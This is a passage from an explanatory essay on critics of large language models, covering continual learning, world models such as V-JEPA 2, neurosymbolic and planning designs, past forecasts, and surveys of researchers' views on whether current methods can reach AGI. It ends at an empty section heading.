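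Sutton told Sequoia that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". Part of his cure is to give each weight its own learning rate. In the example, if the "report" weight hardly moved, training on client reports would lower the "client" weight to −0.50 without affecting board reports. The network would have to learn which weights to protect, which Javed said would mean training a new model from scratch. He also said the method could absolutely work for LLMs, so forgetting is more an objection to how developers train them today than to language models as such.

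Networks can also lose the ability to learn new things. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as that of a network with no intermediate layers. Their algorithm, continual backpropagation, largely prevented the decline by occasionally resetting little-used units to random values. They tested small image networks, so the result does not show how well the method would work in an LLM.

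### A child's words and a model's

Learning on the job also requires learning from few examples. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many.

The comparison overstates the child's advantage in some respects. A child also sees, touches and acts, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution. Karpathy points out that a newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, which it can't have learned by trial and error. He calls pretraining a "crappy evolution", meaning a crude substitute for what animals inherit. An LLM also learns far more from its text than any 13-year-old knows, including dozens of languages and much of medicine and law. Learning grammar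 seems to take much less text, since the winning entry in the first BabyLM competition outscored models trained on trillions of words.

LLMs do learn some things efficiently. Karpathy notes that a model can recite a meaningless string of characters after training on it once or twice, which no person could do. He thinks this ability to memorise makes models worse at generalising, whereas people remember badly and so have to look for general patterns. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

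Reward training is especially wasteful. An attempt of 10,000 tokens may yield only one bit of information. Training then encourages or discourages every step equally, so it also encourages the wrong turns in a successful attempt. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw". A person would review the solution and work out which parts had helped.

In a comment on Patel's essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agrees that models learn less from each example than humans do and are worse at judging their own work, but he regards both as differences of degree that are shrinking. He also expects AI to automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best humans, because a developer can make up for inefficient learning with more data, practice and computing power, then copy the result to every user. If he is right, sample efficiency affects the cost of AGI more than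 whether LLMs can reach it. His argument is stronger for skills that many customers share than for one client's preferences, where there may be only a dozen examples.

### Learning without new weights

Models already adapt within a session. GPT-4 got better at base-9 arithmetic when given worked examples, and GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games. Sutton's claim that LLMs make no changes when something unexpected happens is therefore true of their weights but not of their behaviour.

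However, patterns learned in training can override the context. While building nanochat, a small imitation of ChatGPT, in 2025, Karpathy wrote his own routine for coordinating several processors. Coding models kept trying to replace it with the standard one because it was so common in their training data. The Decoder reports that he was later "blown away" by the progress of coding agents, which he had dismissed months before. His change of mind suggests that the agents had improved, but not that this weakness had gone.

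A model with a long enough context could carry what it learns from one day to the next. Someone who takes in 20,000 words a day at work accumulates about 2.6 million words in six months, or 3.5 million tokens. Several leading models already accept about a million tokens. But at Llama 3's 320 kilobytes per token, storing six months of work would take over a terabyte for each user, and models don't use everything in their context equally well. Ali Modarressi and colleagues tested this in 2025 with NoLiMa, a benchmark that hides a fact in a long text and asks about it in different words. For example, if the text says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, the question may be which character has been to Dresden. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% on texts of 32,000 tokens. Newer models probably do better, but absorbing months of corrections is much harder than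 finding one fact.

Letting a model keep notes takes fewer resources than updating its weights. In a 2025 experiment, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues let models keep a "cheatsheet" of useful strategies as they worked through a series of problems. On a puzzle that requires combining four numbers to make 24, GPT-4o's success rate rose from about 10% to 99% after it found a short Python program that solved the puzzle and saved it for reuse. The improvement lasted from one problem to the next without any change to the model's weights. But a program can be written down in full, so the result does not overcome the problem in Patel's saxophone example, in which the written instructions leave out most of the skill.

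### Changing the weights during use

Frequent retraining is already in commercial use. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. In September 2025 the company reported that it was updating Tab's model several times a day, with rewards based on whether users accepted its suggestions. A new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These are the company's own figures, and accepted suggestions are not always correct.

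Javed accepts that Cursor's system is continual learning but calls it very inefficient. Each update pools data from a large number of users, which protects the model's earlier knowledge but prevents any one user from teaching it anything personal. He does not want to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what it learns. Defenders of LLMs expect this kind of system to improve gradually. A co-author of AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress, commented under Patel's essay that developers might add new training every week, then every day, until something more elegant replaced it.

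In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested something closer to Karpathy's idea of sleep. They gave a seven-billion-weight Qwen model a short passage, had it write out what followed from the passage, and trained it on its own notes. They then asked it questions about the passage without showing it again. The original model got 32.7% right, and training on the passage alone raised this to 33.5%. After reinforcement learning had taught the model to write notes that were useful for training, it got 47.0% right. So a model can learn to turn what it reads into lasting knowledge. But when the researchers made one update after another, the model's accuracy on earlier passages declined.

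### A test both sides could accept

Patel's practical standard is that an AI video editor should, after six months of working for him, understand his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would. In 2025 he gave even odds that AI would meet this standard for white-collar work in general by 2032, while the AI 2027 co-author gave even odds by the end of 2028. None of the experiments above followed one system through a job for months, so they don't show whether AI can meet it.

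A fair trial would start an AI system and a new human employee on the same day and give them the same ordinary feedback, with nobody at the AI company preparing data for the system. At the end, both would do new tasks from the same job. To pass, the AI would have to improve about as much as the person after a similar number of corrections. It would also have to do as well as before on a broad set of unrelated tasks, to rule out catastrophic forgetting.

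Javed's standard also requires a system to unlearn. He describes people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and at first cannot walk, but relearn how over two or three years by watching their feet. The trial should therefore reverse something that held throughout the system's training, such as a standard way of organising code, and check whether the old habit disappears for good.

A system that has frozen weights but keeps good notes might pass all these tests. It would meet the condition in Silver and Sutton's footnote but not Javed's requirement that a system be able to update its weights. Javed would then need to name a job that the system still could not learn.

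## What the critics would build instead, and how much of it current systems contain

Sutton and Javed are building an agent whose weights never stop changing. LeCun, Marcus, Chollet and Kambhampati each have their own design, and the five designs conflict with one another. AI companies still use parts of several of them, and both critics and defenders of LLMs count the results as evidence for their side.

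### LeCun's planner

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun describes an agent made of six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world from sensor readings. An actor proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts the resulting states, and a cost module assigns those states a number that LeCun likens to discomfort. The actor adjusts the sequence to minimize the predicted cost, carries out the first action and starts again. A short-term memory stores states and costs, and a "configurator" prepares the other modules for the current task.

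The world model is a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A system that predicts video pixel by pixel wastes effort on details that nobody needs. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of the position of every leaf beside a road. A JEPA uses an encoder to turn a piece of video and the piece that follows it into two lists of numbers, and learns to predict the second list from the first. The encoder can leave out whatever is unpredictable. But it could also produce the same list for every video, which would make the predictions perfect and useless. To prevent this *collapse*, researchers add a term to the loss that forces the lists to carry information about the video.

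*V-JEPA 2* (2025), from Meta, is the best-known test of this design on real robots. The researchers trained an encoder with a billion weights on 22 million videos and images. They then froze it and trained a smaller predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with the gripper's position in each frame. To set a task, someone shows the system a picture of the desired result. The system looks for the actions a₁ to a_T that minimise:

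E = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

z represents the current camera image, s is the gripper's state, P is the predicted representation after the actions, and z_goal represents the picture of the result. The bars mean the sum of absolute differences. In the reported comparisons, the system planned one action ahead. It evaluated 800 candidate actions, drew 800 more near the best ones, and repeated this for ten rounds. It then moved the gripper by at most 13 cm and took a new camera image.

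The researchers tested the arm in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that had learned to imitate recorded robot movements. Each figure averages 20 trials.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
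| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

The researchers also planned with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia. Cosmos took four minutes to plan each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, even though it evaluated only a tenth as many candidates. It never completed the pick-and-place task. These results support LeCun's case against predicting pixels, but the smaller number of candidates may also explain some of the failures.

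People did an important part of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied pictures of two intermediate stages, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination. In LeCun's design, such subgoals should be found by the configurator, which he described in 2022 as the most mysterious part of the proposal. The researchers also moved the camera by hand until they found a position that worked. *V-JEPA 2* reports that predictions become less accurate as the system chains more of them together, because errors accumulate. LeCun makes the same objection to LLMs, so replacing tokens with abstract representations does not remove the problem.

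LeCun's 2022 paper also required a world model to represent several possible futures, but V-JEPA 2's predictor produces only one. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, describes a probabilistic version that researchers had so far studied only in theory and on toy problems.

Language models may still be useful to robots, despite the comparison with Octo. In April 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence released π0.5, a robot controller built on a model trained on images and text. It tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, a harder job than moving a cup across a table.

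### A proof with narrow conditions

A JEPA could predict well and still represent its world incorrectly, as the orbit network did with gravity. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that this will not happen under certain conditions. They assume that hidden variables, such as an object's position and colour, determine each image in some complicated way. The network receives pairs of images taken close together and learns to give both images in a pair similar representations. An extra term in the training objective keeps the representations as a whole close to a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve).

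Suppose each hidden variable has a correlation of 0.9 with its own value a moment later. A linear function of the variable also has a correlation of 0.9, while a purely quadratic feature has 0.9², or 0.81, and a purely cubic one 0.9³, or 0.73. Training rewards high correlation, so the best representation consists of the hidden variables themselves, apart from a rotation. Klindt and his co-authors also show that planning with this representation works as well as planning with the hidden variables, provided the rotation does not change the costs.

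The proof requires the hidden variables to be Gaussian and independent of each other, and to change in a simple, steady way. Klindt and colleagues prove that, among worlds that meet the other conditions, the guarantee holds only for Gaussian ones. A kitchen does not meet these conditions, because a cup is either on the table or on the floor, and its position depends on where the saucer is.

The way researchers collect the data matters too. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) reports an experiment with a simulated robot arm. When the training images covered the arm's positions evenly, the network recovered the true joint angles with an R² of about 0.95. When the images came from goal-directed movement, R² never exceeded 0.5. The Manhattan route networks likewise learned a better map from random walks than from efficient routes. An LLM-style transformer and a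 JEPA therefore share this weakness, so it is a poor reason to prefer one to the other.

JEPAs are also brittle. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) introduces a set of standard tests for world models. In results reported by Tech Times, one model pushed an object into place in about 51% of attempts, but this fell to about 12% when the colour of the agent doing the pushing was changed, and to about 6% when the background colour was changed. These are small research models. The one in *LeWorldModel* (2026) has 15 million weights, though it plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained networks. Their failures are little evidence of the limits of JEPA, just as GPT-2's mistakes were little evidence of the limits of LLMs.

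### What AMI Labs has shown

AMI Labs had no product or research result when it raised its $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said that the company "starts with fundamental research", as quoted in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion*. He expected the company to need about a year to produce something that real products could use.

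LeCun has published research since then, but the paper on LeJEPA gives his affiliation as New York University. In September, Michael Rabbat, AMI's head of world models, still described the company as in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. AMI does not appear to have published a system that outsiders could compare with V-JEPA 2.

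LeCun and Randall Balestriero made the boldest recent claim in a study posted on 29 October. According to Cadot (2026) in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, they say that a small model with well-chosen training data forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. Other researchers have had little time to check this, and a better internal picture does not by itself make a system more capable. Another JEPA paper from the same month, *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026), lists real-world data as a next step and describes planning as slow and dependent on a goal that somebody provides.

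### Symbols beside the network

Marcus would combine neural networks with a symbolic system, which stores facts as explicit statements and applies rules to them. The network would handle messy input such as images and everyday language, and the symbolic system would draw conclusions that follow with certainty, in steps people can inspect. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus also called for a large store of explicit knowledge and built-in models of things such as objects and people.

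He has mostly argued for this approach rather than built it, and one of his favourite examples is DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from January 2024. Given a geometry problem in a formal language, a symbolic engine derives everything that follows from the stated facts. If the theorem is not among the results, a language model trained on 100 million machine-generated examples suggests an extra point or line, and the engine runs again. The engine derives every step of the final proof, which ensures that the proof is valid. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), compared with 14 for the engine alone, so the language model contributed a great deal.

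Geometry suits this method because mathematicians had already expressed its facts in exact symbols. A symbol such as "clean" is harder to define for a household robot that must decide whether a cup needs washing. *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025) explains that a neural network spreads its knowledge over a vast number of weights, so translating that knowledge into symbols and back requires complex mechanisms. It reports that researchers have found no universal way to combine neural networks and symbolic systems.

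### Guessing and checking

Kambhampati proposed his design in the 2024 paper *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. An LLM receives a problem and proposes a plan. Separate programs convert the plan into a form that checkers can read. Some checkers test firm requirements, such as whether each action is possible or the total cost fits the budget, while others assess style. A controller combines their feedback into a new prompt, and the loop repeats until the plan passes every check or the attempts run out.

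If each attempt has an independent chance p of being correct and the checkers never make mistakes, the chance of success within k attempts is:

P(success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that is right 10% of the time has about a 79% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts, but more attempts don't help a model that never produces a correct plan. On a travel-planning benchmark, Kambhampati's group raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate from about 4% to about 20%. The checkers can guarantee only the requirements they test, so someone has to write down every one that matters.

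Chollet's design takes a few examples of a task and searches for a program that reproduces all of them, then runs that program on the new case. It builds candidate programs from a library of simple operations, such as rotating a shape or counting objects. With 100 operations, there are 10 billion possible programs of five steps. If a neural network can narrow each step to the five most plausible operations, only 3,125 remain. Chollet hopes such a system will also save the useful programs it finds as new building blocks, to shorten later searches.

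The system checks each program against the task's examples, so nobody has to write a verifier for each task, but a wrong program may fit a handful of examples by accident. Most of the evidence for the approach comes from systems that use an LLM to write the programs. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each ARC puzzle, and GPT-4o did far better this way than when it answered directly. In 2023 DeepMind's FunSearch used a language model to write and improve programs for a mathematical problem about sets of points with no three in a line. It found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions; the previous best had 496.

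### Reward from the start

Sutton's agent receives observations and a reward at every moment, and has no separate training period. It learns a value for each situation, which estimates the total reward to come:

V(s) ← V(s) + α · [r + γ · V(s′) − V(s)]

After moving from situation s to s′ and receiving reward r, the agent shifts its old estimate towards r plus γ times the value of s′. The number γ discounts later rewards, and α sets how much of the gap the shift closes. Suppose the old estimate is 5, r is 1, s′ has a value of 10, and γ is 0.9. The agent then shifts its estimate towards 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so with α at 0.1 the estimate rises to 5.5.

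In August 2025, Sutton presented a fuller design called OaK, for "options and knowledge". The agent picks out features of its experience that seem worth controlling, such as being at a doorway. It sets itself the task of bringing each one about, learns a skill for doing so, and learns to predict the outcome of using that skill. It can then plan in large steps, such as "go to the door, then to the kitchen", without considering each small movement. It repeats this process throughout its life.

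Reward learning has produced superhuman players of Go and chess, where a computer can simulate millions of games, but nobody has demonstrated OaK as a whole on a large problem. OaK depends on networks that keep learning reliably, and Sutton's fix for networks that lose their ability to learn has worked mainly in small ones.

### Where the designs conflict

| Critic | Built-in structure | Explicit symbols | Main learning signal | Language model |
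|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Fixed modules and some hard-wired costs; learned knowledge | No | Predicting observations | At most a supporting part |
| Marcus | A lot, including basic concepts | Yes | No single one; explicit knowledge as well as learning | One component |
| Chollet | Core Knowledge and a library of operations | Yes, as programs | Fit to a task's examples | Optional, as a guide for the search |
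| Kambhampati | Rules and checkers for each field | Yes, in the checkers | No new one; uses existing LLMs | Yes, to propose answers |
| Sutton | As little as possible | No | Reward | No |

Marcus and Sutton are furthest apart on built-in structure. Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* reviews chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, he writes, researchers built their own knowledge into their systems and did well for a while, then lost to general methods that made better use of growing computing power. He names two such methods, search and learning, and concludes that developers should build systems that can make discoveries rather than systems that contain what people have already discovered.

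Marcus replies that the winners had built-in structure too. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, began with the rules of the game and a method for searching possible moves. Sutton recommends search in his essay, so this objection is weaker than it looks. He and Marcus actually disagree about whether designers should supply knowledge about the world, such as the fact that objects persist, or let the agent learn it.

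Defenders of LLMs often quote Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" because LLMs improve with more computing power. But LLMs use that computing power to absorb human knowledge, and Sutton told Patel in 2025 that they might become another example of the lesson if agents that learn from experience overtake them.

LeCun and Sutton disagree about reward. Sutton co-wrote *Reward is Enough* in 2021, and LeCun answered it in 2022 by arguing that a reward is a single number and carries little information, so an agent that relies on rewards needs a huge number of trials. He would train most of the weights by predicting observations, and give reward a minor role. LeCun also rejects Marcus's symbols. He wants the network to learn representations that make reasoning a smooth optimisation problem, though he allows for conventional search when an agent must choose between distinct options, such as turning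 left or right.

Some of these conflicts are more about emphasis than principle, and engineers can combine the parts. *GURU* (2026) proposes a system for spacecraft and nuclear reactors in which a JEPA predicts what will happen, a symbolic verifier checks the plan, and a third component stops the system from acting in unfamiliar conditions. Engineers can also add language to a JEPA. LeMagIT describes VL-JEPA, a model for images and text that LeCun and several future AMI employees published in December 2025. It reportedly matched somewhat larger models at understanding images with just over a third as many decoding operations.

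### Whose idea was it?

Leading AI systems now run code, search the web, learn from rewards and submit their work to automatic checks. In his July 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus argues that a Python interpreter is a symbolic system because it stores values in variables and applies exact rules to them. Grok 4's score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from about 25% to about 39% when its developer, xAI, gave it tools. These included web search, so some of the gain may have come from looking things up.

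Marcus anticipated something like this in December 2022, when he forecast that trustworthy general AI would need explicit tools for reasoning and planning, and that LLMs would be only part of the solution. He also expected it to need more built-in knowledge, but the recent gains have not come from building in more knowledge. The model itself learns when to write a program and what to put in it.

Some of the gains also do not depend on symbols at run time. In 2024 DeepMind needed a formal proof checker to reach the silver-medal standard at the IMO. A year later, systems from DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard by writing proofs in ordinary language. Gemini 3.1 Pro, without using tools, also competed with the best classical planners. Marcus can answer that symbolic checkers may have supplied rewards during training. They would then have been useful in training, but the finished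 model would reason without them, contrary to what he had led readers to expect.

Whether current systems support Marcus's proposal depends on how broadly one defines "neurosymbolic". Jensen and colleagues include LLMs that call symbolic tools among current efforts in the field, but describe a much closer integration as the long-term goal. If Marcus adopts the broad meaning, he was right that neurosymbolic systems would do better than networks alone. But an LLM with a Python interpreter is also what the extended claim describes, and Marcus denies that claim. If he counts the success of such systems as evidence for his own design, he must also count it as evidence for the extended LLM route.

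The word "concession" is historically misleading. In October 2021, in the paper that introduced GSM8K, OpenAI had a model produce 100 solutions to a math problem and trained a second model, a verifier, to pick the best one. Two months later the company described a version of GPT-3 that used a web browser. Both papers came out before Marcus's best-known article on the limits of deep learning and well before Kambhampati named LLM-Modulo. In June 2024, before the first reasoning model was released, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner included tools and longer reasoning in his forecast of rapid progress. So not all defenders of the extended claim came up with it after scaling alone had disappointed them.

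Kambhampati and Sutton have a better claim to some of the credit. Kambhampati fairly describes reward training as a way of compiling a verifier's judgements into the model that proposes answers. Sutton has spent his career arguing that machines should learn from reward. In an experiment published in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek applied reward training directly to a pretrained model, and the model's accuracy on a competition mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. But the model had first learned to imitate text, which Sutton regards as the wrong place to begin.

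In December 2024 Chollet speculated that o3 worked much like the system he had proposed, except that its neural network guided a search through possible chains of reasoning instead of programs. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, however, described o3's predecessor, o1, as just an LLM trained with reinforcement learning, and o3 as the result of more such training. LeCun's ideas have contributed least to today's agents. These agents do not plan by comparing predicted representations, and their progress owed much to reward, which he had given a minor role.

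### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| LeCun, January 2022: no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", will learn that pushing a table moves the object on it | Failed; chatbots answered such questions within about a year |
| LeCun, June 2022: giving an LLM-style model a new goal as it runs is essentially impossible | Failed in practice; agents now receive goals as text |
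| Marcus, December 2022: GPT-4 will still make things up and reason unreliably | Held |
| Kambhampati, February 2024: LLMs cannot plan by themselves | Held for models of that time; failed for those of 2026 |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | Failed for the software industry as a whole |
| Marcus, in a bet with former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, December 2024: AI will not manage eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027 | Not yet due |

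LeCun could defend his first forecast by saying that a correct sentence about a table is not physical understanding. But he based that forecast on the claim that no text contains the necessary information, and the models learned enough of it from text to answer. He could defend the second by saying that an instruction in a prompt is not an objective function that the system minimises. That would preserve a point about architecture, but the forecast would then not cover what users can get an LLM to do.

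Marcus's "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" (*Nautilus*, March 2022) is harder to assess. He wrote that scaling might already be approaching diminishing returns, and that larger models were beginning to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. His first claim does not distinguish his view from the optimists', because the scaling law itself implies diminishing returns: each doubling of computing power cuts the loss by only a few per cent.

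Marcus's statement about reasoning was more specific, and it soon looked wrong. In 2021 forecasters working for the researcher Jacob Steinhardt predicted that the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, would be about 13% by mid-2022. Google's Minerva reached 50% three months after Marcus's article. With one attempt per problem, Minerva scored 14% with 8 billion weights, 28% with 62 billion and 34% with 540 billion. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised the largest model's score from 34% to 50%.

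Marcus's narrower claim, that next-token prediction at ever larger scale would not be enough, has held up better. Ilya Sutskever, who had led much of OpenAI's work on scaling, told Reuters in November 2024 that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Progress continued because developers added reward training and longer reasoning. That progress contradicts the title of Marcus's article, because reward training is also deep learning and adjusts a neural network's weights by the same basic method as before.

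At Davos in January 2025, LeCun gave LLMs, the current approach, three to five years. He said that within five years, or by January 2030, "nobody in their right mind would use them anymore", at least as the central component of an AI system. So far, Quartz calls world models a "side bet" beside the tens of billions of dollars that companies spend on language models, though spending is weak evidence about which technology will win. The qualification about the central component may make the forecast hard to judge, because both sides could claim to have been right if the leading system of 2030 joins a language model to a learned simulator. AMI's plan for a "universal world model" is even harder to test because LeCun has given no date for it, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

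## What surveys show about how many researchers agree

The critics disagree about what to build, but many other researchers share their doubts about current methods. In three surveys between 2022 and 2025, respondents judged whether current methods would be enough, either for AGI or for every important problem in language processing. No more than 27% said yes in any survey. None of the questions was about LLMs alone, and each survey reached a small and partly self-selected share of the field.

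### The 76% figure

The most quoted number comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. AAAI (2025) surveyed its community to accompany a report on the future of AI research, which a panel of 24 experienced researchers wrote between summer 2024 and spring 2025. The survey received 475 responses. About 67% of the respondents gave academia as their main affiliation, and 19% worked in corporate research. A fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

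*Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, replaces "current approaches" with "language models". The change seems harmless, since anyone who doubts that any current approach will scale to AGI also doubts that LLMs will.

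But the question was only about scaling. A researcher who expects AGI to come from an LLM with some new kind of long-term memory could answer "unlikely", and so could Hassabis, who thinks AGI may need further breakthroughs. The 76% therefore most clearly rejected the scaling-only claim. Their answers also count against the extended claim only if they regarded reward training and tools as current approaches. Respondents may well have differed on this, because OpenAI had released its first reasoning model only in September 2024.

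The 76% also represents fewer people than it seems to. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* presents it as a share of all 475 respondents, but respondents chose which themes to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% those on public perceptions of AI, and 31% those on AI in robots and other physical systems. If between 31% and 55% answered the AGI questions, that would be 147 to 261 people. The sceptics would then number 112 to 199, or 24% to 42% of all respondents. Most of the rest would have given no opinion.

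The people who choose a theme may also differ from those who skip it. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter that Rodney Brooks chaired in the same report, warns readers about this bias. Among those who chose its theme, 79% disagreed that perceptions of AI's capabilities match reality, but people tired of hype have more reason than others to answer questions about it. The direction of the bias is harder to guess for the AGI theme, which could attract both enthusiasts and people who think the idea is a distraction.

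On the reasoning theme, AAAI asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require, and 61.8% of respondents said at least half. It is unclear how strongly this supports Marcus, because "half" could be measured in different ways. An LLM that calls a Python interpreter is about half symbolic by number of main components, but hardly symbolic at all by number of computing operations. Only 23.7% of respondents on this theme thought that a process must use a formal system and a solver to count as reasoning. Kambhampati was on the panel and co-chaired the reasoning chapter, so the report is not fully independent of the critics.

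### Whether existing paradigms can produce AGI

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 respondents about a different statement, "Existing ML [machine learning] paradigms can produce AGI", and 27% agreed or strongly agreed. The statement covers more than LLMs, since reinforcement learning without a language model is also an existing paradigm. It also doesn't limit developers to scaling, so agreeing with it requires less confidence in present systems than the AAAI question does.

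Field, however, defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. This is close to Hassabis's demanding standard, so someone might expect LLM agents to do most desk work within a few years and still disagree with the statement.

The 27% also does not mean that the other 73% disagreed, because respondents could choose a neutral answer. The average answer was 2.54 on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), with 3 as neutral. That is mild scepticism on average, but opinions varied widely.

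The averages differed greatly by occupation. Safety researchers, who study how to prevent AI from causing serious harm, averaged 3.57, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. But the groups are very small. All nine averages that Field reports for safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, so only about seven of them seem to have answered. The industry averages fit a group of 14. Most of the safety researchers also came from a single Cambridge fellowship programme, which funded the survey, so their optimism about existing methods may not be typical of safety researchers in general.

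### Beliefs about colleagues' beliefs

Doubts about scaling predate ChatGPT. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science concerned with human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They analysed answers from 327 people, about 5% of those who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years.

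One statement was that scaling up established techniques, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve any important practical problem in NLP. Only 17% of those who took a side agreed. On average, respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree. This was the survey's largest gap between what people believed and what they thought others believed.

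Part of the gap could come from how the researchers collected the guesses. Respondents picked one of five bands, such as 0–20% or 40–60%, and Michael and colleagues averaged the midpoints. Respondents with no idea probably picked the middle band, which would pull the average towards 50%. But respondents also underestimated support for the opposite view. Half thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, and 51% said the same of strong built-in assumptions designed by experts. Guesses for these views and a related one were 12 to 19 points too low. A pull towards 50% cannot explain guesses well below 50% for views that half the respondents held.

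NLP researchers in 2022 seem to have overestimated how many of their colleagues believed in scale. Michael and colleagues suggest that popular discussion of large models did not reflect the views of the research community as a whole. About half the field agreed with Marcus about the need for built-in structure, but a researcher who held this view could easily have felt isolated.

Of the same respondents, 57% agreed that recent large-scale models, including language models, were significant steps towards AGI, which each respondent could define in their own way. Many of them must therefore have thought that scale was bringing the field closer to AGI but would not be enough to solve even the field's own practical problems. These views fit the component claim well.

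Specialists in language were almost evenly divided on Bender's argument about form and meaning. Just over half (51%) thought that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. The figure was 67% for a model that also had other input, such as images or sensor data, but a third still doubted that the extra kinds of data would be enough.

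### What respondents think LLMs lack

Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, asked more directly about LLMs. Between November 2024 and January 2025, they received 303 complete responses from researchers in NLP, machine learning, neuroscience, cognitive science and other fields. Respondents selected the criteria that mattered to their own idea of intelligence, then those they thought current LLM-based systems lack.

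| Criterion | Important to intelligence | Lacking in current LLM systems |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Generalisation | 86% | 54% |
| Embodiment | 23% | 53% |
| Perception | 63% | 47% |
| Knowledge acquisition | 79% | 44% |
| Interaction with an environment | 45% | 43% |
| Problem solving in a familiar domain | 74% | 32% |
| Achieving goals | 55% | 32% |

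The top four failings closely match the critics' main objections. Kambhampati studies planning, Marcus has written about generalisation for decades, and Højer and colleagues define adaptability partly as handling novel tasks, which Chollet set out to test. But only between 50% and 60% of respondents selected each failing.

Respondents who left a criterion unticked did not necessarily think that language models met it. Only 53% ticked embodiment, meaning being situated in a physical environment, although a chatbot has no body. Some people probably skipped criteria that they considered irrelevant to intelligence or were unsure about. The percentages in the last column may therefore understate how many respondents would have named a failing if Højer and colleagues had asked about each criterion separately.

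About 71% of respondents disagreed that current LLM-based systems are intelligent, including 31% who disagreed strongly. About 60% also disagreed that future systems based on similar technology would be intelligent, but strong disagreement fell to 16%. The second question was awkwardly worded because it began with the condition that current systems do *not* satisfy the respondent's criteria, so it did not strictly apply to anyone who thought they did. "Similar technology" could also mean either a larger ChatGPT or any future agent that contains a language model.

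Neither question mentions AGI, and judgements about intelligence can differ widely from judgements about what a system can do. Respondents also marked which of a list of animals and machines they considered intelligent, and LLM chatbots ranked between ants and amoebas. Ants cannot write working programs, so many respondents evidently were not judging performance at human tasks. Someone who denies that LLMs are intelligent in this sense could still expect them to meet OpenAI's work-based definition of AGI.

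### Which researchers are most doubtful

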